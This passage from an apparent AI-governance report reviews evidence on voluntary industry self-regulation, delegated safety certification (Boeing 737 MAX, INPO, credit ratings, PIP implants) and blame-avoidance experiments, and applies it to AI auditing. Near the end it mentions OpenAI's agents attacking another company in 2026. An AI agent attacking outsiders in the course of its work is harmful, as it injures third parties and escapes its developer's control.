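Economists who corrected for selection bias reached conflicting answers. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that membership significantly reduced chemical firms' emissions between 1991 and 1993. Innes and Sam put that estimate at less than 19 per cent. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 groups of manufacturers and attributed the decline to a trend that had nothing to do with the programme. (Madhu Khanna wrote the first of these articles and Neha Khanna the second.)

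Innes and Sam also allowed for yearly trends, but estimated that membership had reduced emissions by more than 45 per cent of members' 1990 level. This may be too high, because their model assumes that every firm's emissions followed the same yearly trend in pounds. If every firm had cut its emissions by 40 per cent for unrelated reasons, the average member would have cut nearly eight times as many pounds as the average non-member, and the estimated effect of the programme could have included some of that difference. They also found that at least 70 per cent of the effect came in the first year, which seems fast for firms that had just joined and might have needed new equipment.

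Data on individual factories did not settle the dispute. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 programme, and found that factories with their own commitments did no better than the rest. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participating factories did cut emissions faster.

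Expected regulation probably explains some of the decline. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer, though these made up less than 15 per cent of the emissions. In 1990 Congress had also told the EPA to write technology standards for many hazardous air pollutants. Khanna and Damon found that the prospect of avoiding liability and compliance costs gave firms a strong reason to join. Innes and Sam found that firms in states with more Sierra Club members per head were more likely to join and also polluted less, as one would expect if firms were trying to prevent stricter laws.

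All of these studies may underestimate the effect of a regulatory threat, because a new law would bind every polluter. If the threat leads members and non-members to cut pollution by the same amount, comparing the two groups will show no effect from the programme, even if the cuts were large.

Innes and Sam also found that, by 1995, membership had reduced inspections by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 per cent. The EPA had said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. This is unusually direct evidence that a government does less when firms volunteer. Doing less may be reasonable, since inspectors could spend the time on firms more likely to break the law. But if Vidovic and Khanna are right that the emissions would have fallen anyway, the government got little in return for relaxing its checks.

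### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to join. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) explain that the programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not say how far any firm had to reduce its pollution. Using less office paper was enough to meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Firms assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

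King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much each plant should emit given its size and products, and found that members tended to be dirtier than expected. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, they found no significant effect of the programme, but this was a weak test because few firms joined or left during the period. Their main explanation was opportunism, with some firms using membership as a "smoke screen" that made it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad.

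*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equalled about four years of reductions.

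One of their instrumental variables used the other plants a firm owned. In an example from their working paper, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join the programme, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana. That pressure would not directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there would be due to the programme. This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana. The working paper, which covered fewer plants, had found no average effect on pollution per employee, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But neither version contains evidence that membership reduced pollution.

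In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found better results for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for which firms joined, the economists estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69 per cent. This result was only marginally significant. When they instead matched similar plants, they still estimated a reduction, but of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

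Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to who benefits. A firm that prevents an explosion saves on liability and insurance, and getting managers to pay attention is often enough to prevent one. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Responsible Care seems to have helped firms do what was already in their interest.

### What changed after outside certification

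The trade association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify its members. Audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later wrote that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme "achieve its promise".

Later studies were less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over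 the same years.

The auditors' task may explain this. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado note in a 2013 draft that auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and did not require any particular level of emissions. Outside audits have worked better under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The same draft describes the two most systematic studies of that standard, both of which found that certified facilities reduced pollution more than others. The evidence therefore doesn't show that audits are useless, but auditing a firm's procedures is a poor substitute for limiting its pollution.

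The history of Responsible Care also gives a rough idea of how long voluntary practice can take to become law. According to the 2013 draft, laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. By that standard, three years without a federal AI statute is not especially slow. But a chemical plant probably changed little between 1988 and 2002, while AI developers replace their best models several times a year.

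### Inspections, late joiners and a health programme

In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep their promises to self-regulate. They looked at American factories covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the EPA that they would find and report their own violations. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Heavy inspection therefore seems to support voluntary effort, but promises made mainly to escape a penalty may be unreliable.

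In a 2010 study, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found a similar difference between early and late joiners of Climate Challenge, a programme in which American electricity companies promised the Department of Energy that they would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Between 1995 and 2000, members as a whole did no better than non-members. Early joiners did reduce their emissions, and they had faced more political pressure in their home states. Late joiners mostly benefited from the programme's reputation without reducing their emissions. Late signatories of the White House AI commitments also scored worse than early ones, though many were in different businesses.

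From 2011, the government invited food and drink companies, among others, to make pledges under England's Public Health Responsibility Deal, such as reducing salt or labelling calories. Cécile Knai and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the food pledges in 2015. They judged that 37 per cent of the companies' actions were clearly under way already and another 37 per cent possibly were. The pledges also left out some of the most effective measures, such as changing prices and restricting marketing. Many progress reports were too vague for the researchers to tell what a company had done.

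Before 2011, the Food Standards Agency set voluntary targets for salt in particular foods and checked companies' progress. The Responsibility Deal that followed was also voluntary, but its oversight was looser. Anthony Laverty and colleagues found in 2019 that the yearly fall in daily salt intake slowed after the deal began, from 0.20 to 0.11 grams for men and from 0.12 to 0.07 grams for women. They estimated that the slowdown caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018. The deal may not explain all of the slowdown, because progress might have slowed anyway once companies had made the easiest cuts.

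### The size of the effects and the conditions for success

In 2007, the economists Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer brought together studies of seven prominent environmental programmes, including 33/50. The typical effect was a reduction of about 5 per cent, according to Resources' *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*. That is worth having if it is cheap, but Morgenstern and Pizer found it hard to justify relying on voluntary programmes when a government wants dramatic changes in behaviour.

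Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined the results of nine studies and also found that voluntary programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall partly blamed the programmes' weak goals, since firms outside a programme sometimes set themselves stronger ones (Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations*, 2008).

| Programme | Measurable target | Outside check | Legal pressure | Estimated effect |
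|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | National target, but none required of each firm | Public emissions data | New air pollution standards expected | Disputed, from none to a 45% reduction |
| Responsible Care, before audits | No | No | Mainly existing law | No reduction in pollution, possibly an increase; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, after audits | No | Audits of management systems | Most of its practices already covered by law | No detectable further change |
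| Climate Challenge | Firms chose their own | Limited | Varied by state | None on average; early joiners cut emissions |
| Responsibility Deal | For some pledges | Limited | Weak | Most food actions probably already under way |

King lists impartial evaluation and pressure from governments or campaigners among the features of successful programmes. The evidence for pressure is fairly good, since it appears in the studies of 33/50, Climate Challenge and the Clean Air Act. Measurable targets are probably necessary too, because without them neither an auditor nor a regulator can show that a firm has failed. The evidence is weakest for outside checks used alone. However, these are only a few programmes, and they differed in many other ways.

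### How far the results apply to AI

AI has too few frontier developers for this kind of study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in a working paper that nearly all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. Even if three of six developers joined a programme and all three then did better than the other three, this would prove little, because chance alone would produce that result one time in twenty.

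A small industry may, however, regulate itself better. A chemical firm could break its commitments unnoticed among about 160 members of Responsible Care, whereas people would notice if Google or OpenAI ignored a shared promise. King and Lenox also found that large and well-known firms were more likely to join, since they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Free-riding may therefore be milder among AI developers than it was among chemical firms, at least for promises that outsiders can check.

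AI developers' safety promises are harder to evaluate because AI has no measure comparable to pounds of benzene released. Researchers could count safety staff, or the days between a model's final test and its release, but these measure effort and are weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A government testing body could run the same attacks on every new model and publish how many succeed. This would be closer to an emissions figure, although developers might train their models to resist those particular attacks. The attacks would also become outdated, whereas the 33/50 programme could track the same 17 chemicals for years.

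Incident reports have a different weakness, because counting them could penalise the more careful company. King and Lenox warned that members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. An AI developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and discloses what it finds could likewise look worse than one that doesn't search.

The most severe harms are too rare to study statistically. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 serious accidents in 23,780 yearly observations of plants, and their main result was still only marginally significant. If six AI developers had disasters at the same rate, there would be one about every 13 years, and it would take nearly 4,000 years to record 304 of them. Governments will therefore never have statistical proof that voluntary promises prevent catastrophes.

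The contrast between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI better than the percentages do, because some harms fall on the developer and others fall on outsiders, as with chemical firms. Judging by the chemical industry's record, voluntary promises are most likely to help prevent the theft of model weights and least likely to help prevent someone from using a model to attack other people. An auditor who checks only that the developer has a procedure is unlikely to change this.

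## Case histories of safety checks handed to industry

The programmes described so far asked firms to do more than the law required. Governments also hand over some of the checks that the law requires. In delegated certification, a public authority lets the regulated firm or a private body certify that a product is safe, though the authority usually still writes the standard.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, has delegated some of its safety checks to industry for more than 50 years. Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than any official does, and hiring enough officials to match them would be expensive. A company engineer can also approve a test report without waiting for a government office. Most countries' aviation authorities delegate for similar reasons, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight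 Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

Defenders of delegation point to how safe flying has become. The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) gives a fatality rate for US airlines of 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 and 0.6 in 2019. But those figures cover only US airlines, so they leave out the 346 people who died on Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft the FAA had certified.

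### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. It gave the 737, a 1960s design, larger engines in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

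The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers to act on its behalf, and each had a contact at the agency. Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose and managed these engineers itself, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the FAA in this way. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 Boeing employees doing this work.

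*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of what followed. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

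Boeing expanded MCAS in the meantime. It had originally designed the system to act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at those speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees a second, a full movement took about nine seconds. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

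Some of the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew about these weaknesses:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the engineers knew of the test, and House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
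- In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the engineers agreed to the plan.
- In December 2015 one of them asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS misbehave. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- In 2016 one of them questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no requirement and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard of the concern.

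On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. House staff could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The pilots fought the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Regulators then grounded the MAX, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months (Shepardson, 2021, *US audit report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of Boeing 737 MAX*).

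### How far delegation was to blame

The FAA initially kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses for MCAS, and delegated it only in December 2016 and January 2017, many months after the redesign. The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee stressed this when it defended delegation as "appropriate and effective". The committee had spoken to the FAA, Boeing and other experts in what it described as a collaborative review, not an investigation.

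The late handover is good evidence that the FAA did not simply leave MCAS to Boeing. It also means that the FAA still had the power to reject MCAS when Boeing made it more dangerous, and did not use it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety information reached the FAA too late to influence the design, in fragments spread over several documents, and that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the redesign. FAA officials could make little use of their power to reject MCAS without knowing what it did.

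Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff had watched it work during test flights. If so, officials had pieces of the information but nobody combined them. Delegation may have contributed to that failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had so little involvement in it. When officials seldom review designs, they get less practice, which becomes a reason to delegate more. This plausibly explains how a state loses expertise, although nobody measured the skills of FAA engineers before and after the 2005 programme, and tight budgets could have had the same effect.

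The investigators also found causes that had little to do with delegation.

| Finding | Connection with delegation |
|---|---|
| Engineers acting for the FAA did not pass on test results and concerns | Direct |
| In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who answered perceived undue pressure | Direct, since Boeing employed them |
| The FAA had too few experienced engineers on the project | Partial; hiring and budgets also mattered |
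| MCAS relied on one sensor and could repeat its commands | Boeing's design choice, though a closer review might have caught it |
| Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds | None |
| Boeing could certify the MAX as a change to a 1967 aircraft | None |
| Lion Air's previous crew did not record how they had regained control | None |

The immediate problem was the design of MCAS. The FAA (2021) listed its reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues in its review. Specialists on the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS, though they thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority supervises it properly. On this evidence, delegation did not cause Boeing's mistakes, but it removed a good chance of catching them.

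The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which is more worrying than if they had broken it. Boeing's staff didn't disclose the simulator test because no rule required them to report it, and the FAA relied largely on what Boeing told it to decide which items needed attention. This was close to mutual free-riding, since each relied on the other to notice what mattered, but Boeing also had its own reasons to avoid attention, because extra training was expensive and its schedule was tight.

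Congress had been moving towards more delegation, and in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, it passed a law telling the FAA to make full use of it. In December 2020 Congress repealed that instruction and made it illegal to interfere with the engineers who act for the FAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The new law also gave the FAA direct approval of each of these engineers and provided for FAA advisers to keep in touch with them, as AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reported. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

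Congress kept delegated certification even after 346 deaths. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains that the law left the basic framework in place but tried to strengthen it. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had improved the structure of its delegated unit, but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through their pay. By June 2026 the FAA had completed all but two of the Department of Transportation OIG's 14 recommendations, and one of those two concerned the rule on changes to old designs.

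### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A valve had stuck in much the same way at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the Pennsylvania operators. That December, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running reactors, share lessons and inspect one another.

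The political scientist Joseph Rees told the story of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which U.S. utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. A careless utility therefore endangered the others, which gave them a reason to make it improve. Most utilities also held regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by sharing what they knew.

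INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities and spends around two weeks watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but Rees describes a yearly meeting at which chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. The ratings also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO.

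The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, backs INPO's oversight with its power to fine a utility or close its plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, which he likened to a gorilla in the closet.

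American reactors did become more reliable. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Reactors' output rose from 56 per cent of their maximum in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also ordered new equipment, better control rooms and more training. Operators were gaining experience with reactors that had been new in the 1970s, and utilities had a financial reason to improve because they lose a lot of money whenever a reactor stops. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. INPO probably deserves most credit for better management and daily conduct, because the NRC concentrated more on equipment and INPO's inspectors had run plants themselves. But this is an inference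 from what each body did, and the shutdown figures can't confirm it.

In 1985 the NRC also chose to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes for nuclear workers instead of writing a binding rule, although Congress had told it in 1982 to set training requirements. The industry's programme may well have been good, but it was not a legal duty. A campaign group sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court decided that Congress had meant mandatory requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993.

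INPO and the NRC have missed some of the same serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, but neither body's inspectors had noticed it.

### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

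A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the main agencies began charging the companies that issued the debt. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used ratings from recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Other regulators also used these private judgments in their safety rules, to limit the risks that banks, insurers and pension funds could take.

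Before 2008, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities, and many investors could buy only those with a high rating. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire whichever gave the best one. A strict agency would lose the fee, while investors would bear the losses from a lenient rating years later. The official inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

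The agencies may also have made honest mistakes. Their models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, and many investors who paid for their own research made the same error. Ratings from the 1970s provide better evidence on the effect of fees. In a 2012 study, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to the same corporate bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, and its ratings rose mainly on bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. Corporate bonds are simpler than mortgage securities, but the comparison isolates the effect of fees unusually well because the same two agencies rated the same bonds.

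A 2006 law let the SEC register and inspect credit rating agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of their ratings, so it could do little about a bad one. In 2010 Congress set up an SEC office to examine the agencies every year and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

### European certifiers and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a manufacturer of a risky medical device must get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that a national government has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Once certified in one country, the device can be sold throughout the EU.

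Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its silicone breast implants. PIP later began filling most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never inspected PIP's purchase records or tested an implant. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

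PIP deceived its certifier, and a French court sent its founder to prison for fraud. But the certifier's duties were also weak. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general obligation to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. A certifier that checks only what the manufacturer expects it to check will seldom find such evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration sent its own inspector to the PIP factory in 2000 and wrote to the company about serious faults in how it made a different, saltwater-filled implant. This suggests that inspections could have uncovered the factory's problems.

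The European Union passed stricter medical device rules in 2017, and they took effect in 2021. Certifiers must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples, and national and European experts jointly assess the certifiers. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifiers. The rules also created such a backlog that in 2023 the EU gave makers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. Closer checking can therefore harm patients who need a device by slowing its approval.

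### Comparing the four cases

| | Boeing 737 MAX | INPO | Credit ratings | PIP implants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the checker? | Boeing, as employer | All utilities, through membership | The issuer of the debt | The manufacturer |
| Could the firm choose its checker? | Yes, with limited FAA involvement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who could overrule the checker? | The FAA | The NRC, by closing a plant | Nobody, on the content of a rating | National authorities |
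| Did one failure hurt all firms? | Mostly Boeing | Yes | Yes, but after years of fees | Mostly PIP |
| Did the state keep its own expertise? | Partly, but little on MCAS | Yes, with inspectors at every plant | Very little | It varied by country |

Industry paid the checker in all four cases, including the successful one, so industry money alone does not ruin a check. INPO's inspectors depended on the utilities as a group, and a utility that disliked its rating could not hire a more lenient inspector. The other firms had more control over who checked them. The bond study found an effect on ratings when the payer changed, which supports the idea that such control matters.

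The power to overrule a checker was not enough either. The FAA and the French authorities both had it, but used it only after people had been harmed. Besides that power, the INPO case had a regulator with its own staff inside the plants and an industry that feared its weakest member. Because both were present, the comparison can't show which did more, or whether either would have worked without the other.

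These four cases were chosen because they are famous, so they also cannot show how often delegation fails. The FAA approved more than 4,000 major modifications to aircraft between 2013 and 2017, and few people have heard of them. The cases don't show that officials would have done better by themselves either, since the NRC missed the hole at Davis-Besse. They are good evidence against sweeping claims, such as that industry can never police itself or that a firm's reputation is enough to keep it honest. They also show in detail how a check can fail, which a study of averages rarely does.

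AI most resembles the weaker cases in who pays the auditor. Developers that signed the White House accord hire their own auditors, as debt issuers and device manufacturers do, although some proposals would limit developers' choice of auditor. The accord doesn't assign any official to overrule auditors, but the government has shown that it can take a model off the market.

AI developers suffer less from one another's failures than nuclear utilities do, even though a disaster at one might bring a crackdown on all of them. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in 2026, its rivals kept their customers and Congress passed no law. The developers also compete directly, unlike the utilities of 1979, so an inspector from Google inside OpenAI would learn things OpenAI wants to keep secret. An AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would probably need to employ its own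 inspectors and pay them well.

The FAA had decades of expertise to lose, whereas governments are still building theirs in AI. CAISI, the US testing body, will keep its expertise only if it keeps testing models itself after private auditors arrive. Those auditors will also have fewer technical standards and accident records to draw on than the engineers who approved the MAX. Aviation has detailed standards and a century of crash investigations, yet its experts still misjudged how quickly a pilot would react. The FAA also had five years to certify the MAX, while an AI developer may release several new models between INPO visits.

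## Experiments and cases on who gets blamed when safety is delegated

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could say that Boeing had not explained what MCAS did, and Boeing could say that it had told the FAA many times. An official who expects such a dispute has a reason to delegate safety work, apart from cost and expertise, because someone else may be blamed if the work goes wrong. Arranging responsibilities for this purpose is called blame avoidance.

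Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about getting credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver listed "passing the buck" as one strategy for avoiding blame. The US Congress did this with military bases from 1988 by letting independent commissions choose which ones to close, so that no member had to pick a particular town. The bases did close, and Brookings' *Policy leadership and the blame trap* recommends such commissions as one way out of a political stalemate. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, argues that blame can also be useful because it can help to pin down who is responsible.

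Responsibility can also become unclear when nobody is trying to avoid it. Thompson (1980) pointed out that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. This is known as the problem of many hands. For example, a drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, noted that investigators and courts had still not entirely settled which companies and people were responsible.

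Thompson advises describing the failure more narrowly. In the Gulf case, particular people skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well, even if perhaps no one person caused the pollution. He also recommends naming someone in advance to watch for weaknesses in an organisation and get them fixed. If that person neglects the job, everyone knows whom to blame for the neglect, even if many others contributed to the disaster.

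### Dictators who could delegate

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame a person can avoid by delegating. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points. One student, the "dictator", could split the points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for the two receivers. The dictator could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

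The receivers mostly punished whoever had made the choice. The table gives the average number of points they took after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The second player, when the dictator could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |
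| A die, after the dictator delegated to it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating therefore spared the dictator more than two-thirds of the punishment, and the students seem to have expected this. When receivers could punish, 56 per cent of dictators delegated, compared with 17 per cent when receivers could not. Delegating also earned the dictator more, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, receivers did not punish delegating dictators more harshly as the rounds went on, and delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five.

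Delegation did not leave the receivers worse off, however. With punishment but no delegation, 38 per cent of the groups got the unfair split. With both, the figure was 39 per cent, because many second players chose to be fair. There were fewer than 40 groups in each version, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an earlier experiment, by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which delegation led to more unfair outcomes.

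The stakes were small. A point was worth three Swiss francs, or about $2.40 at the time, so the harshest possible punishment was about $17. The design also deliberately left out good reasons for delegating, such as the other person's expertise. The experiment is strong evidence that people will delegate to avoid punishment, but it can't show how much any real government delegates for that reason.

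Later experiments suggest that blame shifts only if the other person makes some kind of choice. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports that dictators escaped some punishment even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers punished this intermediary more than if the dictator had chosen directly, but not if the intermediary merely triggered a random draw. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame*, a spokesperson announced the dictator's decision, and receivers responded by punishing both of them more often and more heavily. A government would probably escape little blame by having a company announce its policy, but it might escape a good deal if an auditor with no real power to stop models signed off on them.

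### Surveys about public services

Voters might be less forgiving of a politician than students are of each other. In *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, James, Jilke and colleagues (2016) showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly maintained streets in an imaginary town. They told one group that local politicians managed the repairs, another that a unit of the local government did, and a third that a private company did. They didn't tell a fourth group who managed the repairs. Everyone then rated how much the politicians were to blame, from 0 to 100.

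| Who managed the repairs | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Politicians | 80.6 |
| A private company | 77.9 |
| A unit of the local government | 76.4 |
| No information | 75.4 |

The differences are much smaller than those in the Zurich experiment. Delegating to the local government's own unit lowered blame by about 4 points compared with politicians managing the work. Delegating to a private company lowered it by less, and that drop could have been chance. The two kinds of delegation differed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance as well, so James and colleagues' conclusion that delegating to public managers reduces blame and contracting does not is too strong. The clearest result is that politicians got the most blame when people knew they were personally involved.

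*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (2025) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people and found that contracting to a private company did reduce blame, though such effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea than in the West. A survey experiment by Marvel and Girth (2016) found only mixed evidence that people blame politicians less when a contractor provides the service. Party loyalty can matter more than contracting. In one study that James and colleagues cite, people tended to blame officials of the opposing party for the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

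Potholes are also a poor proxy for a catastrophe. After a serious attack, people would want to know who had let it happen, and a government that had left safety to the developers might be blamed more for having done so. Survey experiments on what leaders say after a crisis have found that accepting responsibility preserves more public support than blaming subordinates.

### When the more dangerous choice brings less blame

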